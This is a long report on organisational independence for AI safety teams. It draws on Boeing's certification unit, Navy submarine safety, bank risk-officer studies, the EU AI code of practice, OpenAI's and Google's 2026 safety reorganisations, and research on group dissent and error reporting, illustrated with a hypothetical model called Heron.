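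Boeing reorganised the unit in 2021 so that it was no longer under the design engineers and business divisions. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members. Congress had ordered an outside review, and an expert panel spent a year on it, interviewing more than 250 people. The panel's findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

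The panel found that the new structure made retaliation harder but still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough decisions. Some engineers in the unit had almost no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. When employees reported a safety concern, a manager in their own reporting line could investigate it. Some told the panel that they had missed an expected raise after speaking up, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

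Efforts to protect the unit may have made people more guarded. Some Boeing engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with its members, and some interviewees thought that others mistook heated discussions for interference. Supporters of an advisory role worry about this. The panel responded by making clear that members could mentor engineers and help them prepare their evidence without breaking the rules. Having a regulator behind them also didn't guarantee that members' decisions would stand. The panel heard of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA staff overseeing them, without consulting either.

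The panel did not say how many people had suffered retaliation. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which could have made them more cautious. But the panel also looked at documents and seven surveys, and its findings about reporting lines don't rest only on employees' impressions.

In January 2024, shortly before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 Max in flight. The FAA then gave Boeing 90 days to produce an action plan instead of the six months the experts had proposed, according to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. A senator at the hearing said interference was still happening. In its September *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations.

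The FAA had also taken away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, which clear individual aircraft before delivery. It did this for the 737 Max in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them in alternate weeks. In July 2026 it said Boeing could again issue all the certificates for both models, as reported in Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026). The decision followed an eight-month review, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026).

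The FAA seems satisfied with Boeing's production and quality systems, but that doesn't show that certification staff feel free to refuse approval. Approving a new design is also separate from clearing each aircraft. Airways Magazine's *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification* reported that Boeing appointed Doug Ackerman to review its certification processes while the 737-10 and 777-9 still faced approval work.

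| | Navy submarines | Space shuttle in 2003 | Boeing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the requirements** | Technical authority | Shuttle programme | FAA |
| **Who checks compliance** | Separate compliance office | Safety staff at NASA's centres | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and FAA staff |
| **Who pays the checkers** | The Navy, outside the programme | Largely the shuttle programme | Boeing, for its own employees |
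| **Main weakness** | Narrow scope and slow work | Checkers depended on the programme | Managers could affect checkers' pay and careers |

### How much of this applies to AI companies

At a 2024 workshop, Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation that does nuclear and biological work, suggested adapting nuclear safety methods to AI (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). This would be difficult because AI companies have few agreed requirements. The Navy knows what pressure a pipe has to withstand, and each new class of submarine builds on the specifications of earlier ones. But nobody has comparable experience of how much help with biology makes a model too dangerous to release. A technical authority at Heron's developer would have to invent many of its own standards, and the product chief could reasonably dispute them.

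AI companies also move faster. GPT-6 Astra went from warning to release in under four weeks, while a submarine spends about three months in final trials. Usually, nobody outside an AI company can block a release. The Navy can refuse to accept a submarine, and an airline can't fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, but if Heron's head of testing refuses to sign, the company may be able to launch the model anyway. Navy managers who go on sea trials share the danger, whereas most of the people Heron might harm have no connection with its developer.

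Even so, a company could separate the power to launch from the power to grant exceptions. Heron's product chief could still make the final decision on the launch date, but someone else would decide whether the ambiguous biology result satisfied the company's policy. That person could attach written reasons and an expiry date to any exception, so that exceptions didn't pile up as they did at NASA. This would work even with imperfect standards, because the people under deadline pressure couldn't reinterpret a standard the week before launch.

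The company could also copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope. "The model is safe" is too vague to certify, but an auditor can check whether the testers used the final version of the model, whether the biology filter was switched on, and whether the company completed the second trial it had promised. A technical authority could require evidence for these things and leave the remaining judgement about danger to the executives. However, a company could pass every check and still release a dangerous model, because the checks cover only what people already know how to verify.

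Independent funding is easier to copy. The board could fund Heron's testers directly and give them enough computing power and expert staff to run their own trials, which the shuttle's safety staff couldn't do. Boeing's engineers could have a new supervisor on paper while the old one still influenced their pay, which suggests checking afterwards whether the change at Heron has taken effect.

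## Whom the safety function reports to

An organisation chart can be a poor guide to whom a safety team answers to. Boeing gave its certification engineers new supervisors, but the old ones still influenced their pay. Studies of how banks with different reporting lines fared in the 2008 financial crisis favour independent risk staff, though they don't prove that independence made the difference. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to the people who build its models, and Google moved one of its safety teams further away. Critics of both moves said they made the teams less independent.

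### How a reporting line affects judgement

Suppose Heron's head of testing reports to the product chief. That reporting line can affect what the head concludes about the biology trial, even though the chief never dictates the conclusion and would be offended by the suggestion.

The chief rates the head's work once a year, and both remember that the head asked to delay the previous model. That model caused no trouble, so the chief may sincerely believe the head has poor judgement. The head gets a smaller bonus. The chief doesn't mean it as a punishment, but it gives the head a reason to be less insistent about Heron.

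The budget can have an effect much earlier. Heron's biology trial gave an ambiguous result partly because it was so small. If the chief set the trial's size in the annual budget, that decision made a clear warning less likely long before anyone had a launch date to defend.

Promotion affects the junior testers too, who will notice if the chief gives the head's job to someone accommodating. Access to the board matters because the chief may shorten the head's six pages about the biology trial to two sentences for the directors. The directors would then not learn that the graders disagreed, even though nobody had lied.

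Moving the head of safety to a different boss changes these pressures but doesn't remove them. If the head reports to the company's top lawyer, who worries about lawsuits, the testers may learn to put less in writing. A boss who gets blamed for every incident but gets no credit for launches may reward them for exaggerating risks.

A company can also split the safety team's reporting line between management and the board. Internal auditors, who check whether a company's controls work, commonly report to the chief executive on everyday administration and to a board committee on anything that could affect their judgement. The committee approves their budget and plan of work, and has a say in hiring, paying and dismissing the head of internal audit. Heron's testers could work beside the engineers every day under a similar arrangement.

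### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies organise these relationships with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in 2013 and revised in 2020. The first line is the people who take risks in their work and have to manage them. The second line sets limits, monitors the first line and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and tells the board what it finds.

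In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) applied the model to AI companies because it is often unclear who is responsible for managing their risks. He expected the model to expose risks that nobody was covering, make existing precautions more effective and help directors oversee management.

| | In a bank | At Heron's developer |
|---|---|---|
| **First line: takes and manages risks** | Traders and loan officers | Researchers, engineers and product managers |
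| **Second line: sets limits and challenges** | Chief risk officer and compliance staff | Dangerous-capability testers and launch reviewers |
| **Third line: audits both** | Internal audit | Internal audit, if the company has one |

Operational managers, the first line, stay responsible for their own risks. In a footnote to *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Schuett writes that they would ultimately have to establish the risk management system that EU law requires. Heron's product chief therefore couldn't leave biological risks to the testers.

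Safety teams don't fit neatly into this scheme. Safeguards staff who build Heron's biology filter do first-line work, since the filter is part of the product. If the same people judge whether the filter is good enough, they are also the second line, reviewing their own work. An official at NASA's Johnson Space Center was in this position before the Columbia accident. A company can avoid the problem by having someone else test the filter, but in a new field the people who understand the filter best may be the ones who built it.

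The third line is easy to neglect, and Schuett argues for creating it in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors could check facts as SUBSAFE's auditors do, and could also find out whether Heron's product chief received the testers' whole report. Outside testers can't easily do this because they usually have access to the model but not to the emails about it.

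### Evidence from American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) wrote the best-known study of risk staff in banks, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013. They built a Risk Management Index to measure how strong and independent a bank's risk staff were. The index covers whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is.

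For their 2010 working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli collected this information by hand for the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Companies that scored higher in 2006, before the crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In the later version, Ellul and Yerramilli added that these companies also had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during the crisis.

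The researchers also followed the banks from 1995 to 2010. A higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, meaning smaller losses on the bank's worst days in the stock market. It was also associated with a higher return on assets, so strong risk staff don't seem to have cost these banks much profit in ordinary years. This is evidence against the worry that independent checkers mainly get in the way. But the index combines several features, so a bank could score well because it paid its risk officer generously, regardless of whom that officer reported to.

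Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared up to 372 US banks by whom their chief risk officer reported to. They measured performance in 2007 and 2008 by return on equity and by the return from holding the bank's shares throughout. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better, which mostly meant losing less, than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as how many directors were independent, mostly showed no benefit, and some were associated with worse results.

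This is the most direct evidence for giving a safety team a reporting line to the board, but it comes from a single crisis, and the measure of success was the shareholders' money. A bank eventually loses money on its bad loans, while Heron's developer would bear little of the harm from a weapon. A better reporting line could therefore protect the public without improving the developer's results.

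### Why causation is hard to show

A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the officer had done nothing.

Suppose there are 100 banks, half with cautious boards and half with bold ones. Of the cautious boards, 80% appoint a strong risk officer, compared with 20% of the bold ones. In a crisis, 10% of the cautious banks and 40% of the bold banks suffer heavy losses, regardless of how strong their risk officers are. Strong officers work at 50 banks, 40 cautious and 10 bold, and 8 of these banks suffer heavy losses. Of the 50 banks with weak officers, 17 do. Banks with weak officers therefore suffer heavy losses about twice as often, even though the officers' strength has no effect.

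Real boards seem to behave somewhat like this. According to *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), the limited evidence suggests that a bank's wider governance determines how strong its risk staff are, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with the problem by adjusting for each bank's size, profitability, governance and the link between its chief executive's pay and performance. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. The result still held after they accounted for the possibility that a bank's past risks had shaped its current controls. But something else could have changed at the same time as the controls. For example, a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut the riskiest lending in the same month.

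The bias can also run the other way. A bank planning to take bigger risks may hire a stronger risk officer to manage them, and a simple comparison would then understate how much the officer helped. A randomized experiment would settle the matter, but nobody is going to run one on the reporting lines of large banks. The two studies make it more likely than not that independence helps, but they don't show how much Heron's developer would gain by changing only one reporting line.

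### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

HBOS, a large British bank, dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in late 2004. In 2009, Moore told a parliamentary committee he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture had outrun its controls. He said his replacement came from the sales side and had never worked in risk management. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a takeover and public money to survive.

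Moore's clearest warnings concerned sales to ordinary customers, while HBOS's largest losses came from lending to businesses, much of it on property. The bank could have done everything he asked about sales and still made those loans. People often say he predicted the disaster and lost his job for it, but the bank disputed his account of the dismissal. An investigation by KPMG supported the bank, although KPMG was also its auditor.

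His case is better evidence of how little standing the risk staff had. A parliamentary commission that examined the failure in 2013 found that they had low status compared with the divisions they were supposed to check. The commission also harshly criticised the three lines model, which British banks had adopted with their regulators' encouragement. It thought the model had blurred responsibilities and given banks a false sense of security, while risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge anyone. An AI company could make the same mistake if it copied the model's structure without giving safety staff the pay and authority that are supposed to go with it.

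Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and the bank didn't name a successor until the end of December. In March 2023 the bank revealed losses on bonds that had fallen in value as interest rates rose. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed within two days.

The bank's problems began before the eight months in which it had no risk officer and rates rose fast. It had bought most of the bonds while it still had a risk officer, and the Federal Reserve's review found that it had been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers changed an assumption in their risk model, which made the problem look smaller without reducing it. Their bonuses depended on short-term earnings and returns and didn't take risk into account. A new risk officer could have objected to all this but would have started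 with a balance sheet that was already dangerous. The vacancy was probably less a cause of these problems than a sign that the bank's leaders felt little need for a risk officer.

### Rules on independence in banking and criminal law

Regulators have turned some of these lessons into rules. Large US banks must have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. In Switzerland, the financial regulator FINMA's *Circular 2017/01 Corporate governance banks* makes the board responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. That makes it harder for a chief executive to quietly dismiss an inconvenient risk officer.

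Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both failed in 2023 with such rules in force. *Bank Governance* (Becht, Bolton and Roell, 2026) argues that policymakers learned the wrong lessons about governance from the 2008 crisis. AI companies shouldn't treat the banking rules as a finished design.

The US Justice Department's guidance on corporate compliance programmes, last updated in September 2024, helps prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and how severely to punish it. Prosecutors ask where compliance staff sit in the company, whether those staff report directly to anyone on the board, how often they meet directors and whether senior managers attend those meetings. They also ask who decides compliance officers' bonuses, raises and dismissal, how their pay and rank compare with those of other departments, and how many have left.

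Two of the questions would be especially revealing in an AI company. Prosecutors ask whether the firm has stopped or changed any deals because of compliance concerns, and whether it spends far more on technology for finding business than on technology for finding wrongdoing. For Heron's developer, the equivalent evidence would be a list of launches the testers had changed and a comparison of the computing power that testers and product teams received. But the department applies this guidance only when it suspects a crime, and releasing a dangerous model may not be a crime.

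### The EU's code for AI companies

The European Union has written rules of this kind for AI developers in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security covers systemic risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

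The code divides responsibility for these risks into four jobs. Someone on the supervisory side of the company, such as a board committee, oversees the whole process. Executives are responsible for managing the risks and may delegate parts of that responsibility to the heads of research or product. At least one executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk work. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that this work is adequate. The last three jobs correspond closely to the three lines.

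Under the code, the executive who monitors the risks shouldn't also run the activities that create them, such as research and product development. Companies also have to give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that follows the full list is presumed to comply, but it could try to show that another arrangement works as well.

Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code lists signs of one that an outsider could check. In a company with such a culture, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and the people who assess risk have enough independence and the right incentives to do it without bias. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to. They use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy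 every year and doesn't retaliate against anyone who goes to the authorities with concerns about systemic risk.

That list overlaps with organisational health as this report uses the term, especially in how bad news travels upward. Boeing's surveys show why anonymous answers are useful, but also that a company can collect them for years without fixing the problems they reveal. A survey at Heron's developer would help most if the directors saw the raw results and the product chief didn't write the summary.

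### OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI changed whom its safety teams report to. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously a vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*).

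Chen gave practical reasons. The company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions." That role would probably have appealed to the responsible-AI staff who complained that product teams came to them only at the end of a project.

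Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product than one that reports directly to top leadership, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. By TNW's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The company had also dissolved several separate safety teams since 2024, most recently a seven-person mission alignment team whose members it moved to other teams earlier in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

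Some details favour OpenAI. Glaese came from alignment work, and OpenAI's product teams answer to someone else, its president Greg Brockman. So the safety teams don't report to the people responsible for sales. But research leaders have their own reasons to keep going. They want to train the next model, and a pause in training hurts them more directly than it hurts a salesperson. Glaese now has to weigh the drawbacks of a pause herself, and her successor may have no background in safety.

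Glaese's new job also fits awkwardly with the EU code because it combines research and safety. OpenAI could still follow the code by giving the monitoring role to another executive, but if Glaese holds that role, the company has combined two responsibilities that the code separates.

In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In an update to its story, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), TNW pointed out that nobody disputes that the company had divided responsibility by subject.

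There are good arguments for dividing the work. Biology testers who sit with the engineers may learn about a problem sooner, and a central team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten. But dividing the work means fewer people see all the results together. If Heron were slightly worrying in biology, hacking and honesty, three separate leaders might each approve it, and only Jain's equivalent would be able to add up their doubts.

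These teams have also changed leaders often, which is one thing the Justice Department would look at. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness in July 2024 and had left the role by the following April, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to run it in February 2026 and moved to research on self-improving AI about five months later. A leader a few months into the job has had little time to build the standing needed to make an unwelcome recommendation.

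Soon after the reorganisation, OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company could therefore still act cautiously when its safety staff reported to a research executive. Two decisions are too few to show that the new reporting line helped, and both came while OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny. A better test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model when public attention is low, a rival is about to launch, and nobody outside the company knows about a worrying result.

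### Google's transfer of its AI Responsibility team

In late August 2026, news broke that Google would move its AI Responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users.

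Some of the team worried about the change in an internal email and message-board discussions that the *Wall Street Journal* had seen, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relayed the newspaper's account. They feared losing their independence and no longer seeing what the Gemini developers were doing, in which case they might not know what to study. Some asked to move to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

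Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products." Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security were to stay in DeepMind, and that the transferred staff would keep their access to DeepMind's computing power. So Google moved only part of its safety work, though that part included tests for some of the worst harms.

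Google had made nearly the opposite argument in 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams were moving from the company's research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, Global Affairs had already housed a group of about 30 people who reviewed AI projects against Google's principles, before the company transferred most of them to another part of the division.

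The transfer appears to make the team more independent, because it no longer reports to the people who build Gemini. They were under heavy pressure that summer. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, as Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). But a lobbying division also has an interest in the findings. If testers conclude that Gemini gives real help with a chemical weapon, their new managers may have to explain that to the lawmakers they are trying to persuade. Those managers could press for a fix, or prefer that the testers study something else.

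It is too early to know whether the staff's fears were right. Their worry about access seems more serious, because a team that doesn't know what the developers are building can do little with its independence. Even in banking, where risk staff can see every loan on the books, a good position in the hierarchy doesn't guarantee influence. The risk managers in the study of two British banks gained influence largely by building tools that managers used.

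Google could have left the 90 people beside the Gemini developers and moved only the decisions about their pay, budget and leadership to a committee of directors, as companies do for internal auditors. OpenAI could do the same for the teams under Glaese. Directors who meet a few times a year can't judge a biologist's work themselves, so they would need an adviser, and the obvious candidates work in research.

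## Experiments on labels, dissent and conflict in groups

How engineers treat Heron's testers depends on more than who manages the testers. If the chief executive told the testers to act as the opposition and argue against every launch, engineers might tell them less, but executives might hear better arguments. Psychologists and economists have tested both ideas with games, staged debates and surveys of working teams. Their subjects were often students and never an AI company's safety staff, so the results apply to Heron only loosely.

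### How labels affect cooperation

Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. An engineer deciding whether to tell a tester about an odd result faces a loosely similar choice.

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play several rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of the students were told it was the "Community Game" and half the "Wall Street Game", but the rules were identical. For the pilots, the game had similar names in Hebrew. In a comparison of 48 players over seven rounds, cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher under the Community name. People who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but they did no better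 than chance and greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

That famous result came from a small sample of 48 people. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, found a gap about half as large, 18.5 points, among 448 people. They also tested whether the name made players more selfish or only changed what they expected from each other. Some pairs moved one after the other, and in other pairs only one player controlled their own move. The name made no difference in either case. If it had made people more selfish, it should have affected even those who moved second, who already knew what the other player had done.

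Other experiments mostly support this explanation. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) described the same choice as either giving or taking. The wording changed both behaviour and expectations in the prisoner's dilemma, but had no effect in the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no say. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the usual result. That difference also disappeared once the researchers accounted for what the players expected of each other.

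So a label probably matters most while people are still guessing how the other team will behave. An engineer who watched a tester handle last month's bad result fairly has less need to rely on the team's name.

The effect is also less reliable than the original experiment suggests. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists 11 earlier experiments, with results ranging from 35 points more cooperation under the friendlier name to 9 points less. It also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. Players in groups of four each received 20 points and could put any number into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point a player contributed returned 0.4 points to that player and 1.6 to the group as a whole.

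When people played once, the game's name had no clear effect. Over ten rounds with changing partners, players contributed an average of 11.2 points under the Community name, 7.4 under the Wall Street name and 8.3 under a neutral name. The Wall Street result wasn't reliably different from the neutral one, so most of the gap came from the Community name. That name mainly raised contributions among people who had already shown in a separate test that they cared about others' earnings. However, each version ran in only two sessions, and players in the same session influenced one another, so the results are weaker evidence than 188 independent players would provide.

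Small payments may be less of a problem than they seem. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003), in *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, studied a television game show with a similar choice. Almost half the contestants cooperated, whether the stakes were $200 or more than $10,000. But contestants play only once, while Heron's engineers and testers will meet again at the next launch. The experimenters also changed only a name, whereas a chief executive who calls the testers the opposition would probably also judge them by how well they oppose, which gives engineers a better reason to be guarded.

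### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is someone a group asks to argue against a proposal, whatever that person really thinks. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk combined the results of experiments on this method. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report its main result, that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

A group can also use dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, concluded from earlier research that both this method and devil's advocacy work better than following an unchallenged expert. That is a low standard, so if Heron's product chief would otherwise hear only the product team's case for launching, almost any competent critic could help.

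Criticism also takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) tested the methods on fast-rising middle managers rather than students, though still in a laboratory.

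The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a role-played dissenter works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low, and the third either agreed or argued for a high payment. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

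A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. According to Varol (2018), this research found little difference in original thinking between having a devil's advocate and having no dissenter.

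Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, because that person doesn't hold the view they are defending and so can't be talked out of it. A sincere opponent might change your mind or let you change theirs.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no challenge and Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. An assigned critic can improve a decision and still be a poor substitute for someone who believes the criticism. The result for the third kind of devil's advocate is the most worrying for a safety team, because it suggests that Heron's head of testing could sincerely believe the biology result was dangerous and still be less persuasive because arguing against launches was part of the job.

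### Task conflict and personal conflict

Many people believe that a team benefits from arguing about its work as long as the argument doesn't become personal. Researchers call the first kind of argument task conflict and the second relationship conflict, or personal conflict. They also study process conflict, over who should do what, and status conflict, over whose opinion counts for more.

A 2012 meta-analysis by de Wit, Greer and Jehn covered 116 studies and 8,880 groups. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) gives the full results. Yuan, Yin and Sun later updated them with 268 team samples in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*. Both analyses use correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means teams with more conflict tended to have less trust or perform worse.

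| Type of conflict | Example at Heron's developer | Correlation with trust (de Wit) | Correlation with performance (de Wit) | Correlation with performance (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Whether the biology result justifies a delay | −0.45 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| **Personal** | Whether the head of testing is a scaremonger | −0.53 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| **Process** | Who should run the second trial | −0.59 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
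| **Status** | Whose opinion counts for more | No figure | No figure | −0.38 |

Arguing about the task seems to do little for performance on average, and it is associated with much lower trust. But Yuan and colleagues estimated that the correlation between task conflict and performance ranges from −0.48 to 0.30 in most settings. Their estimate for decision quality, the outcome closest to a launch decision, was positive at 0.19, but it came from only eight samples, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.67. De Wit had found that task conflict was less harmful among top managers than in other teams, which would be encouraging for a company's launch committee, but the larger update did not confirm this.

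None of these figures shows that conflict makes teams perform badly, since poor performance may also cause conflict. Yuan and colleagues found almost no link between task conflict and performance in studies that measured conflict first and performance later. The link was clearer in studies that measured both at once, though this difference mostly disappeared when they adjusted for other features of the studies. *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a UIC Business summary from Yuan's university, therefore goes too far in concluding that all forms of conflict undermine teams.

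Task conflict looks worst where it comes with personal conflict. Yuan and colleagues' results imply roughly that

correlation between task conflict and performance = 0.07 − 0.40 × overlap,

where the overlap is the correlation between task conflict and personal conflict within a study. With no overlap, the predicted figure is 0.07, too close to zero to count as a benefit. With an overlap of 0.5, about the average in de Wit's data, it is −0.13, and with an overlap of 0.9 it is −0.29.

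Disagreement tends to turn personal when people hear criticism of their work as criticism of their ability, or assume that the critic means harm. Suppose a tester tells the engineer who built Heron's biology filter that it lets through one dangerous request in 20. The engineer could take this as a fact about the filter or as an accusation of carelessness. If the testers are officially the opposition, the engineer is more likely to hear an accusation, having already been told to expect criticism whatever they do.

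The wording of the surveys supports this account. One questionnaire has questions about debates and discussions, while the most common one has questions about conflicts and disagreements. Studies using the first found much less overlap between task conflict and personal conflict, and a more favourable link between task conflict and performance. So some of what researchers have measured as task conflict may have been hostility.

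Disputes over a veto are usually about process and status, the two kinds of conflict with the worst record. If Heron's testers and product managers have to argue about who may stop the launch while they argue about the biology result, they add those conflicts to the one kind that might help. A company can decide who has that authority months earlier, whomever it chooses. However, these studies looked at conflict within teams, and safety and product staff often belong to separate ones. Yuan and colleagues warn against applying their findings to conflict at other levels.

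### Error reports in hospitals

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared drug errors in eight hospital units. Trained investigators measured the errors separately from her survey of staff. Units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly had more detected errors, although she had expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships.

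Edmondson concluded that the figures depended on both how many mistakes people made and how willing they were to report them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports only 30%. The first would have 16 errors on record and the second nine, so the more dangerous unit would look safer.

Managers treated mistakes differently from unit to unit. In the punitive units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse who had made an error recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the more open ones, managers talked about their own mistakes with staff. These differences appeared within the same hospital, which suggests that the behaviour of an engineer's day-to-day manager may matter more than a company-wide policy on speaking up.

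Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations. The better-run units, for example, might have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. Reported errors can also fall for good reasons. Later research on nursing units linked careful safety habits to fewer reported medication errors, especially where nurses trusted their manager. A company therefore needs a second measure. Heron's testers could look for problems in a random sample of training logs and check what share of those problems the engineers had already reported to them.

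### A safety team told to act as the opposition

If the chief executive makes Heron's testers the official opposition, engineers will probably tell them somewhat less. This could happen at once or build up over several launches, since Liberman and colleagues found a difference in the first round, while in Zurich it emerged with repeated play. The testers could limit the damage by going first, for instance by showing engineers their draft findings before executives see them. In Ellingsen's experiment, the label lost its effect once the second player could see what the first had done.

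Engineers might then report fewer problems, and executives could easily conclude that Heron was getting safer. Edmondson's results are a reason to suspect the opposite until someone has checked the logs.

In the launch meeting, the testers' objections would be better than having no critic at all, but the product chief would tend to discount them. If the testers object to all ten of the year's launches, the product chief can't tell which ones are dangerous, whereas if they are free to approve the eight they consider safe, their objections show which two they consider unsafe. The chief executive could keep some of the benefit of having a critic by asking someone else to criticise each launch plan, while letting the testers say what they actually think.

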